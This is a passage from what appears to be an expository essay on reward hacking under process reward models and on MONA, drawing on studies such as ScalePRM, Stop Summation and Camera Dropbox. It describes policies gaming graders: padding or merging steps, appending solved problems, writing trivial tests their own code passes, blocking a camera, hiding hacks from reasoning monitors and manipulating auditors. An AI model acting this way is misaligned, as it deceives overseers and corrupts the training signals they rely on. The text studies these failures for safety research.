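Under this scheme, the agent must declare after each search whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it used. A program checks that the citations exist and match the declaration. The trainer also picks one random step in each run, swaps the cited results for unrelated text, and checks whether the agent becomes less likely to call the results helpful. If the agent had relied on the results, its verdict should change. Another reward measures whether the cited evidence supports the final answer. As the agent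 improves, the weight shifts from this reward to the correctness of the answer.

This partly answers Byrnes's complaint that a trainer sees only the printout, because the swap tests how the agent responds as well as what it writes. On questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset that requires combining several facts, another language model judged 78.0% of the new agent's answers correct, compared with 67.4% for an agent with the same tools and the usual reward. In a separate test on biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered the score of an agent trained with the usual reward from 38.9 to 31.8, and the new agent's from 45.6 to 43.9.

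The new reward is a proxy too. The swap tests the agent's verdict on the search results but not the reasoning that follows, so a policy could learn to give sensible verdicts and still answer from memory. When the agent has called its results unhelpful, the trainer runs the test in reverse by inserting a passage that another language model wrote to seem relevant to the question. The agent earns a reward for becoming more likely to call the results helpful, even if the passage is false. An agent trained hard on this reward would learn to recognize relevant text, but it could also become easier to mislead with relevant text that is false.

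## How the way step scores are added up can be exploited

A check of the final answer produces one number, which a trainer can use as the reward. Using step scores also requires deciding what counts as a step and choosing an aggregation rule that combines the scores into one reward. Both decisions give the policy something to exploit that an outcome check doesn't have. The policy often controls what counts as a step, because a step is whatever it writes between two tags or line breaks.

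### What each rule pays for

Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to a step with nothing wrong in it, 0.2 to a false step, and 0.6 to a correct step that it is uncertain about. The table applies four common rules to four invented texts.

| Text | Sum | Average | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps, one of them doubtful to the PRM | 4.2 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Five steps, the third one false | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
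| The same false solution with 15 harmless steps added | 17.3 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| One harmless opening sentence and nothing else | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the sound solution deserves a reward, but no rule ranks it alone at the top. Summing the step scores rewards length, so the padded false solution gets four times the reward of the sound one. Averaging removes the direct reward for length, but padding still dilutes the false step, and a policy can score even higher by stopping before any risky step. Under the lowest-score rule, padding gains nothing, but each added step can only lower the reward. This favors leaving out the hard part, and it led one policy to answer every problem with a single empty sentence.

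Whether a policy can exploit the last score depends on what the PRM measures. A value-based PRM estimates how likely the solution is to end in the right answer, so its last score should reflect a mistake in the middle. A correctness-based PRM may score only the last step itself, in which case the policy can get a high score with a good last step despite earlier mistakes.

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, which penalizes solutions with more steps. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. If the policy writes the same reasoning as five larger steps and the PRM still gives each one 0.95, the score rises to 0.77.

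In best-of-N selection, these quirks matter only if the candidates happen to differ in length. RL can lengthen or shorten solutions until the reward mostly reflects the quirks.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

This problem appeared in reinforcement learning long before language models. When a task gives a reward only at the end, an agent may take a very long time to succeed by chance, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. This is called *reward shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Because the agent received a reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, it learned to ride in a loop.

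Suppose a bicycle has to reach a goal 1,000 metres away, and each metre of approach earns 1 point, while no points are lost for moving away (the numbers are invented). Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A loop that takes the bicycle 40 metres closer and then 40 metres back earns 40 points per lap, so 26 laps earn more than arriving. Each reward is for real progress, so the fault is in how the rewards are added up.

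Charging the agent a point for each metre of retreat would repair this, because a lap would then earn 40 − 40 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general theorem. Let Φ, the *potential*, be any function that assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

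F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding this bonus to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also gives a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

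The reason is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. For a written solution, the state is the question plus the steps so far. Take γ = 1 and add up the bonuses over n steps:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these potentials cancel, and the sum is called *telescoping*. If the trainer sets the potential of a finished solution to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the question and is the same for every solution to it. The potentials in the middle still cancel when γ is below 1, although the terms change.

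Suppose the potential is 0.5 for the question alone, then 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 after three steps, and 0 once the solution is finished. The bonuses are +0.2, −0.3, +0.5 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5. If the policy inserts 15 harmless steps that leave the potential at 0.9, each earns a bonus of zero and the total is still −0.5.

### Why step graders rarely have the safe form

A standard PRM's score could serve as the potential because it depends only on the question and the steps so far. GPRM's score could not, because it also depends on later steps. But trainers usually reward the policy with the score itself, not the change in it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction between direct shaping, which rewards the current value of Φ, and potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement. A policy that stays at 0.9 for ten steps collects 9 points under direct shaping but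 only one bonus, for reaching 0.9, under potential-based shaping.

The theorem also assumes that the bonus is added to an original reward. When a PRM is the only source of reward, the total is the same for every solution, so the policy learns nothing from it. If the trainer leaves out the final subtraction to avoid this, the total becomes Φ(sₙ) minus a constant. This is the last-score rule, which depends on the grader being right about the finished text.

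Even where the safe form is available, it gives up much of what people want from process supervision. The theorem holds for any potential, even one from a hopeless grader, because this step feedback can change how fast a policy learns but not which policy is best. A policy that reaches right answers by bad reasoning would earn as much in total as one that reasons well, and the solution with "2 days in a day" would still get full marks. That doesn't matter if the only goal is faster training on problems with known answers. But for the reward to favor reasoning that people endorse, the step scores must change which policy is best, and the result then depends on those scores being right.

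### Step labels from repeated checking

Rahman and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a policy behaves under different rules for combining step scores. Their method, ScalePRM, trains a PRM without human labels or known answers. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 math problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 16 checks of each solution. For each solution, the researchers randomly picked one check whose verdicts matched the majority on every step. They trained the PRM on about 63,000 of these checks.

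The best PRM for RL learned to write out its reasons, mark each step as correct or incorrect, and finish with a yes or no on the whole solution. The method doesn't depend much on a stronger checker. The simpler PRM, which gives verdicts without reasons, scored 65.1 on ProcessBench when trained with a checker the same size as the solver and 67.5 when trained with the larger one.

Rahman and colleagues then used their PRMs to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on 17,000 problems, and compared the result with training on known answers. The table gives average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks.

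| Reward during RL | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the policy before RL) | 34.5% |
| Final answer matches the known one | 43.9% |
| PRM's final verdict, steps marked without reasons | 44.1% |
| PRM's final verdict, steps marked with reasons | 47.4% |

Training with a grader that never saw an answer key thus produced a better policy than training with the key. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each, the lead is only one problem, but it holds on all six benchmarks when scores are averaged over 16 attempts per problem. A control run that assigned rewards by coin flip did not improve the policy.

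The winning reward was the PRM's final yes or no, so the policy earned nothing for individual steps. The step verdicts mattered only because the PRM wrote them before reaching its conclusion. The 47.4% is therefore good evidence for a grader that works through the steps, but much weaker evidence for rewarding each step. On three of the benchmarks, Rahman and colleagues also trained a policy with a grader that gave only a final verdict, and it reached 33.5%. When the grader also judged each step, the policy reached 34.0% without written reasons and 41.1% with them, so most of the gain came from the reasons.

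Majority voting worked well for making labels but badly as a reward. When the researchers skipped the PRM and rewarded the policy directly for agreeing with the most common answer among its 16 attempts, its accuracy at first matched that of a policy trained on known answers. Accuracy collapsed after 150 updates because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Three ways the policy cheated

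In early runs, the policy learned to append a problem it had already solved. One question asks how long a woman's walk takes, including her stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204 minutes. The policy worked out a walking speed of 2.5 kilometers per hour, gave that as its answer, and then solved an unrelated problem, multiplying a small matrix by −½. The PRM judged the matrix problem and gave the full reward of 1.0. Rewards from both kinds of PRM reached the maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy fell to almost zero.

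This trick also worked on the model that gave only a final verdict, but only after about 400 updates. Rahman and colleagues stopped it with a format check that withholds the reward unless a solution has exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Both PRM results in the table above include this check.

*Step inflation* appeared when the researchers added step scores to the reward. Their formula was

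reward = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where n is the number of steps, k the number that the PRM marks correct, and y the PRM's final verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Take a failed solution, so that y = 0, with four good steps out of five. It earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy splits the four good steps into nineteen and leaves the bad one alone, nineteen steps out of twenty are correct, and the same failed reasoning earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38.

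A gain of 0.06 is small next to the 0.6 for a good verdict, but the training method, GRPO, rescales rewards. It takes the 16 solutions to the same problem, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 fail, with eight earning 0.32 and eight 0.38. The average is 0.35 and the standard deviation 0.03, so the short failures get −1 and the padded ones +1. Under a plain answer check, eight wrong and eight right solutions would get the same −1 and +1. On problems too hard for the policy, padding is therefore rewarded as strongly as a correct answer is on other problems.

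The policy did pad its solutions. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps after 80 updates but took 39 steps after 270, using nine steps for a conversion that had taken two. Both solutions correctly reach 70. If the PRM marked every step correct in both, the longer solution got no extra reward, which suggests that the habit had spread from problems where padding did raise the reward. This formula gave the worst accuracy of all the ways Rahman and colleagues tried of using step scores.

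Step inflation also affected a rule that skips the update for correct steps in failed solutions and for wrong steps in successful ones. This rule had the best accuracy on three benchmarks, 44.0% compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer and the PRM detected fewer of their errors over time.

Under a third rule, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, the policy did the opposite and put the whole solution into a single step. This rule gives each step +1 or −1 and divides by the number of steps in the solution. Suppose 16 solutions are all flawless, 15 with ten steps and one with a single step. Each step in the ten-step solutions earns 0.1, and the single step earns 1. The rule then standardizes these rewards across all 151 steps, which have an average of 0.106 and a standard deviation of 0.073. The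 one-step solution ends up with about +12, while the first step of each ten-step solution, whose credit includes the rewards of all later steps, ends up with −0.8. This component made up only a fifth of the update, but it pushed the policy away from good solutions merely because they were divided into steps.

Rahman and colleagues point to penalties on the number of steps as a remedy for both faults of step count, but they give no formula. The penalty has to apply to both too many and too few steps, because penalizing only padding would reward cramming everything into one step.

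### The same point made many times

A fraction can also go wrong when it counts criticisms instead of steps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026) describes a model that compared two responses, wrote critiques and said which response was better. Its process reward was an F1 score, which balanced the share of a human critic's points that the model covered against the share of the model's points that matched a human one. The model repeated identical critiques until its outcome reward fell.

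Repetition could raise this score, as an invented example shows. A human critic makes two points, and the model makes four, one of which matches a human point. The model has covered half the human points, and a quarter of its own points match, so F1 is 0.33. If the model instead makes the matching point nine times, and the language model that does the counting treats each repeat as a separate match, nine of its twelve points match and F1 rises to 0.6. The process reward is all or nothing with a threshold of 0.5, so the repetition turns a failure into a pass.

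The way the researchers combined the two rewards limited the damage. The model earned nothing if it picked the wrong response, whatever its critiques looked like, and the process reward was added only when the choice was right. With this condition, the model averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, slightly above the 62.8% it reached when critiques could also earn a reward alongside wrong choices. With no process reward, it averaged 61.6%.

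The same condition would change the ScalePRM formula to y · (0.6 + 0.4 · k/n). A failed solution would then earn zero however many steps it had, removing the incentive to pad on problems where every attempt fails. But the critique experiment uses a known human preference to decide whether the choice was right, while in ScalePRM the PRM itself produces y. A policy that learned to get a false yes from the PRM would therefore receive both parts of the reward.

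### The case for the lowest score

*Stop Summation* attributes reward hacking with PRMs mainly to summing the step scores, and proposes a method called PURE that uses the lowest score instead. In standard RL, each step gets credit for its own reward and all the rewards that follow. The paper shows the effect on one solution from its training runs, with three steps of preliminary thinking and six of actual work. The PRM gives negative scores to the incorrect steps.

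| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit under the sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit under PURE | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The solution is wrong, and the PRM's scores correctly locate the error. But because the scores are summed, the update makes the three thinking steps more likely and all six working steps less likely, including the correct ones. Repeated often enough, this teaches the policy to think about the problem and never solve it.

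Under the lowest-score rule, the worst step sets the solution's value. That step and the steps before it get its score as credit, because the earlier steps led up to it, and the steps after it get nothing. The table shows a softened version, in which lower scores weigh more but the others still count. Every step becomes less likely, with the largest drop at step 5, the first false step. The rule also keeps the credit within the range of a single score, however many steps the policy writes.

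When the reward was the sum of the step scores, a 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 its average on five benchmarks was around 30, below the 39.5 it had started from. When the reward was the lowest step score, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the policy needed about 30% as many updates as one trained on known answers to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

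PURE with step scores alone matched training on known answers in accuracy. *Stop Summation* reports average accuracies of 49.3 for step scores and 48.3 for answers, but the five step-score results listed beside the 49.3 actually average 48.3. These scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. Picking that checkpoint requires known answers, and a trainer without them might have kept a much worse one, because every run that used step scores alone ended in reward hacking. In the run the researchers plot, the hacking began at update 270, when the PRM's reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply.

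Adding known answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems prevented this within the run and raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain comes from one small benchmark, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the average was 46.0, compared with 45.3 for either kind of reward alone. For all three starting models, the combination's average was 2 to 5 points higher than that of the better single reward. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at update 25 with or without the known answers.

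Using the lowest step score does not prevent every exploit. RL usually compares a solution's reward with a baseline, and the researchers first subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions from each step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and a solution's total reward is 0.8. The solution ends up with 0 if it is written in eight steps and 0.7 if it is written in one. The policy learned to write one enormous step. Spreading the baseline over a fixed number of tokens, the units of text that a model writes, removed this incentive.

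### Faults in the rule and faults in the score

A way to sort these exploits is to imagine a grader that never misjudges a step and ask whether the trick would still pay.

| Exploit | Pays with a perfect step grader? | Remedy that the researchers used or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting good steps into many | Yes | Drop the step average, or penalize step count |
| Putting everything in one step | Yes | Penalize, or stop dividing by step count |
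| Thinking without solving | Yes | Lowest score instead of the sum |
| A polite or empty reply | Yes, since it contains no error | Known answers for some problems |
| Appending a solved problem | No | Format check |
| Repeating a critique | No | Tell the grader to look for repeats first |

Where the answer is yes, the trainer has scored steps on the wrong question or added up the scores badly, and a better rule can remove the incentive entirely. These failures are weak evidence that any step score will fail under optimization pressure. They do count against the claim that step rewards are safer in practice. Several of these rules looked reasonable until a policy trained on them, and checking only the final answer gives the policy no step count to manipulate.

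The polite reply is a borderline case. *Stop Summation* calls this hacking inevitable with current PRMs, but a grader that read the finished text could tell that the policy had not solved the problem. The paper suggests this direction but does not test it.

When the grader itself is wrong, remedies only block the form of the trick that the researchers noticed. *Stop Summation* reports a run with doubled step rewards and some known answers in which the policy began to write long, repetitive texts that still ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM might have caught the repetition, but its training data contained nothing like it. The researchers then used a program to detect repeated passages and gave those texts no reward. This helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

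The same is true of an ordinary false step that the grader mistakes for a true one. No aggregation rule can fix this, because the score is already wrong before it is combined with the others. Under the lowest-score rule, a policy gains by making only mistakes that the grader misses.

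## Are the failures that remain less harmful?

Even if the objection is right and a policy trained hard on step scores learns to write steps that look better than they are, defenders of step rewards can argue that this problem is less harmful than the one it replaces. Their argument depends on how many steps a hack needs.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the program recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, the model has hacked the reward in a single step. If the model writes weak tests so that a useless program will pass them later, the hack needs both steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls the second kind of hack *multi-step reward hacking*. A policy follows an undesired strategy to a high total reward, and at least two of the strategy's steps are necessary for that reward but not sufficient on their own. In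 *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward, such as telling users what they want to hear.

MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't stop single-step hacking. The MONA paper argues that the remaining single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, but its experiments support this claim much less than the claim about multi-step hacking.

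### Training each step on its own score

With rₜ for the reward at step t and γ for the discount factor, ordinary RL trains the policy to choose the action with the highest expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

*Myopic*, or short-sighted, training keeps only rₜ, which is the same as setting γ to 0. A policy trained this way gains nothing by preparing for later steps, whether the preparation is harmful or useful. MONA therefore adds an approval term Aₜ, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task:

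rₜ + Aₜ

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The policy can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

When trainers use RL on PRM scores, an early step usually gets credit for the scores of later steps too. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this teaches a policy to follow a process that looks good and also leads to high rewards later, so it can still learn undesired strategies that nobody detects. The protection against multi-step hacks comes from cutting the link between a step and later rewards, which is a separate change from scoring steps instead of answers.

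The researchers state the effect of the cut as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent can have a control incentive over something if its action affects that thing and that thing affects a reward in the agent's objective. Under ordinary RL, an action affects the current state of the task and, through it, every later state and reward. The objective includes all of these rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but the objective contains only the current reward and approval. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later.

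The theorem does not resolve the objection's main worry, because a model can control approval by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also describes the training objective, not the trained model. A model could pursue a long plan because of goals it picked up in earlier training, or stumble into the first half of a hack because that half happens to look good. The researchers say that MONA gives no guarantee against either.

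### Tests that the policy writes for itself

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems. In the first step, the policy wrote ten tests for a problem. A fixed language model rated each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output correct, but not on how well the tests covered the problem. In the second step, the policy wrote the program and earned the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test rating counted for a tenth as much as the program's score. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary RL also credited the test-writing step with the program's score.

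In an invented example, the rater gives ten varied tests 0.95 and ten copies of a trivial test 0.90, because the repetition looks odd. The policy's program passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the copies. If we ignore the length penalty, ordinary RL gives the varied tests 0.095 + 0.70 = 0.795 and the copies 0.090 + 1.00 = 1.090, so it reinforces the copies. MONA uses only the rating terms, 0.095 and 0.090, so it reinforces the varied tests.

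The experiment showed the same pattern. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary RL earned more of the measured reward, but its programs did worse on high-quality held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL policy was given a problem that asked for a sorted list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA policy wrote a program that sorted the list. Policies under both methods tried the trick during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

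The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it. They think this subtly affected what the policy explored.

Filan raised a more serious doubt when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the researchers. Trivial tests are still correct, so a rater that checks only correctness should reward them as highly as good ones. Under the rater's instructions, trivial tests can even score higher. A test earns 1 point if it is valid and correct and 0.3 points if it is only valid, so ten varied tests score 0.93 if one has a wrong expected output, while ten copies of a correct trivial test score 1.

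Lindner answered that the rater probably favoured more comprehensive tests despite its instructions, much as a person would, and that the model was not initially inclined to write trivial ones. The team had not tried a reward for correctness alone. MONA's good result may therefore have depended on a step grader that judged slightly better than its instructions required. MONA removed the large reward for trivial tests, but it did not supply the preference for good ones.

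Ordinary RL does not always find a multi-step hack. In another environment, the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach two agents to take turns winning auctions at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other, including coded bids, but ended up bidding against each other, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame their training setup for this and call the result inconclusive.

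### The blocked camera

Camera Dropbox is a small simulated world used to study hacks that take many steps, because language models are expensive to train on long tasks. An agent on a four-by-four grid should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. If it first pushes one box in front of the camera, blocking its view, it can push both boxes into the hole.

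Suppose the intended solution takes 6 moves and the hack takes 16. The total rewards are 0.94 and 1.84, so an agent that optimizes over the whole episode prefers the hack. If training counts only the rewards of the next six moves, the agent can't get the second box's reward in time from the starting position, so blocking the camera appears to have no benefit. The number of future moves whose rewards count is the *optimization horizon*. MONA has a horizon of one move, and ordinary RL has a horizon as long as the episode.

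To compute the approval term, the researchers calculated how well a policy that already behaved as intended would do from each position. They then added random errors to imitate a less reliable overseer. With a horizon of one move and accurate approval, the agent pushed a single box into the hole. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. With noisy approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

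When the researchers removed approval entirely, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval. This fits their explanation that the short horizon prevents hacking and the approval makes the agent competent.

In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were still safe because the hack took more moves. But a trainer can use this only if they know roughly how many moves the shortest hack takes. The researchers say that in practice nobody will know, so trainers will have to guess conservatively. A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean a lower reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

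The MONA paper also tests whether the method works only because the agent never discovers the hack. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch.

In all of these experiments, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which real overseers don't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, independent researcher Heath (2026) tested approval learned from sample runs. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict the intended behavior and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their probabilities as the reward.

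| | Ordinary RL | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best run with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary RL and ideal approval come from data the DeepMind team had released, so they confirm its published result without repeating the training. Only the learned-approval figures are new, and the agent in those runs mostly failed at the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. Language-model agents wrote some of the code and ran some of the experiments.

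Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the zero hacking rate may be due to poor training rather than MONA. The classifiers also learned from labeled examples of hacking. Nobody could label such examples in the cases MONA is meant for, where the overseer can't recognize a hack.

### When approval depends on results

Instead of guessing an action's value, an overseer could let another model finish the task and use the result as the approval, but this brings back the incentive to hack. In a third experiment, on loan applications, MONA prevented a multi-step hack that ordinary RL had learned, but hacking returned when the approval came from a frozen model's results.

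In the test-writing task, suppose a frozen model writes a program for each set of tests, and the tests' approval score is the share that the program passes. Trivial tests are easier to pass, so they earn higher approval. The policy no longer gains by cooperating with its own later self, but it still gains by writing tests that the frozen model can easily pass. Although the score is given to a single step, it includes the flawed outcome measure.

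Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results, from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer scores an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | The overseer can misjudge the action |
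| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Forecasters may expect a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation earns approval |
| Uses the real final result | This is ordinary RL |

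They expect the second method in the table, predicting an action's usefulness, to be the right choice in many cases, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

Step graders trained on outcomes belong near the bottom of the table. Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd, whose step labels come from final answers, among the methods that MONA rules out. They also prove that if approval perfectly forecasts the future reward of the best policy, myopic training finds a policy that is also optimal under ordinary RL. They offer this as evidence that MONA need not reduce performance. But when the reward is flawed, the policy that earns the most may be a hack, and training on a perfect forecast would teach it.

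How much this matters depends on whether the policy can influence the outcome measure. On a math problem with an answer key, the policy can't change the key. Outcome-based step scores reward some reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, but they can't train the policy to tamper with the check. If the policy writes its own tests, or works for a user whose ratings it can shape, the same scores can train it to take steps that set up a hack.

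The same distinction applies to mixing step rewards with outcome rewards. In mathematics, mixing them makes sense, since a few known answers kept the policy in *Stop Summation* from collapsing. Where the outcome measure is weaker, Farquhar and colleagues warn that outcome rewards can still cause hacking, while step rewards make the bad process harder to detect. MONA does allow outcome rewards. In the test-writing task, the policy receives the program's pass rate as its reward for the step where it writes the program, but MONA keeps that reward from flowing back to the step where it wrote the tests.

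Some improvements to step graders conflict with this rule. GPRM reads the whole solution before it judges a step, so the policy has an incentive to write later steps that make earlier ones look good. A trainer who wants MONA's protection would have to give up some of GPRM's accuracy.

### Catching the hacks that fit in one step

The test-writing task also allowed a single-step hack. In the second step, the policy could list the ten test inputs and print the expected output for each. This happened in some runs, and Lindner recalled that it was more common under ordinary RL than under MONA. The length penalty of 0.002 points per character discouraged it. Ten special cases of 40 characters each would lose 0.8 points, when passing every test earns only 1. MONA played no part in this remedy, which worked because someone had noticed the hack and it made the code measurably longer.

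Lindner expects single-step hacks to be easier to catch because one step gives a policy less room to deceive. If a policy has 20 options at each step, an overseer judging a single step has 20 possibilities to consider, while an overseer judging ten steps together has about ten trillion. Over many steps, a policy can also reach situations that people don't understand, where they rely more on the reward and less on their own judgment.

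Farquhar and colleagues call the claim about easier detection a "pragmatic argument". The argument requires developers to shrink the steps until they can evaluate each one accurately. They add that each step should be too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to cause unacceptable harm with it, and that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

Smaller steps limit the damage each one can do, but they aren't necessarily easier to judge. Byrnes's email to the bolt supplier, for example, is a very small step but still hard to judge. The earlier PRM experiments give mixed evidence, because anyone reading the output would notice a policy that answers every problem with "Thank you.", while fluent false steps are harder to spot. None of these studies compares how often people catch single-step and multi-step hacks of similar severity.

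Filan describes how a multi-step hack could succeed even though the agent trains on one step at a time. Suppose an AI proposes an unusual corporate structure that would later produce large profits through fraud. An overseer who foresees neither the profits nor the fraud has no reason to approve it, and one who foresees both will refuse. But an overseer who foresees only the profits will approve the structure because of them, and training will then reinforce the setup for the fraud. Lindner agreed that this could happen, particularly with a prediction market, but he found it hard to think of realistic cases in which a person would predict the result well and the means badly.

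Filan suggested that the AI might propose setting up another optimizer, such as a program or a company, with a sensible goal. The overseer can tell that the optimizer will probably reach the goal but not how, so approving the proposal amounts to rewarding the outcome in advance. This failure is more plausible than a person misreading a fully written-out plan, because the proposal doesn't show how the optimizer will reach its goal.

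Monitoring a model's reasoning for hacks also works less well once training penalizes the model for what the monitor finds, because the model can learn to hide its hacks instead of stopping them.

### Karnofsky and Byrnes on flattering steps

Even if nobody can catch every single-step hack, the ones that remain might be tolerable. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* sets out Karnofsky's case for this and Byrnes's response. Karnofsky wants to remove a danger that grows gradually. An AI does something slightly manipulative or grasping in the real world, such as acquiring money or influence that it shouldn't have. Nobody notices, the action improves its results, and training reinforces it. Each later action is a little bolder and better hidden, until the AI can escape control.

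Karnofsky's version of process supervision breaks this cycle by keeping real-world consequences out of training. Auditors score each proposal without carrying it out, and the update affects only the thinking that produced it. If the AI later gains influence by carrying out a step, training never rewards that gain.

Byrnes accepts Karnofsky's answer that flattering proposals are not the kind of fault that leads to catastrophe, and he concludes that the method solves the problem it was designed to solve. But he expects the flattery to gradually turn into manipulation of the auditors. Although training rewards this skill only for getting the current proposal a high score, he worries that it may carry over to other kinds of manipulation.

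The MONA experiments didn't test whether the skill carries over. A direct test would be to train a model to please auditors with its proposals, then measure whether it had become more manipulative towards other people and for other purposes.

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree more about *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behavior in new situations. Karnofsky thinks that, under process supervision, it is noticeably less likely to cause trouble than rewarding unintended outcomes. Byrnes still considers it a massive problem. An AI that thinks for hours before each proposal gets better scores if it plans well, invents its own strategies, recognizes what it is confused about and can predict its auditors' reactions. It would also need these abilities to carry out a harmful plan of its own.

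Training may also supply the motive. Auditors have expectations about the future, so the AI has to form them too in order to predict what the auditors will approve. Proposals with good long-term prospects will tend to score well, so training may reinforce a preference about those prospects along with the desire for approval. Training would correct the AI if it ever gave up approval for a later result, but there is nothing to correct while the two preferences agree. They might conflict only when a capable AI first has the chance to act on its longer-term preferences, and by then the correction would come too late.

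This part of Byrnes's argument assumes that future AI will learn mostly by planning and trial and error, somewhat as a human brain learns during its lifetime. He says it may not apply to language models. The argument also assumes a lot of hidden thinking in each step. If there were very little, he would stop worrying about sudden betrayal, but he would doubt that the AI could do much useful work.

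Byrnes's strongest complaint is that this kind of training makes an AI less useful. He asks readers to imagine an employee who believes that the world will end just before each email goes out, and that his boss will then judge him on how sensible the email looked. This employee doesn't care whether anyone receives the email. Byrnes doubts that an AI trained this way could accomplish anything significant. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to make an AI less useful, since it can't learn a brilliant strategy if its overseer sees no merit in it, and they did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. But they prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, a perfectly optimized MONA policy earns at least as much measured reward as the expert.

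Lindner is more optimistic than Byrnes because judging a proposal is often easier than making one. He often reads a student's research plan and recognizes a good idea that he wouldn't have had himself. Filan proposed testing this with the board game Go. A program would be trained on the approval of a bot that plays like a strong amateur, to see how much better than the bot the program becomes. Go would be a favorable case for MONA, though, because everything the overseer needs to know is on the board.

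## Can stricter checking of steps close the gap?

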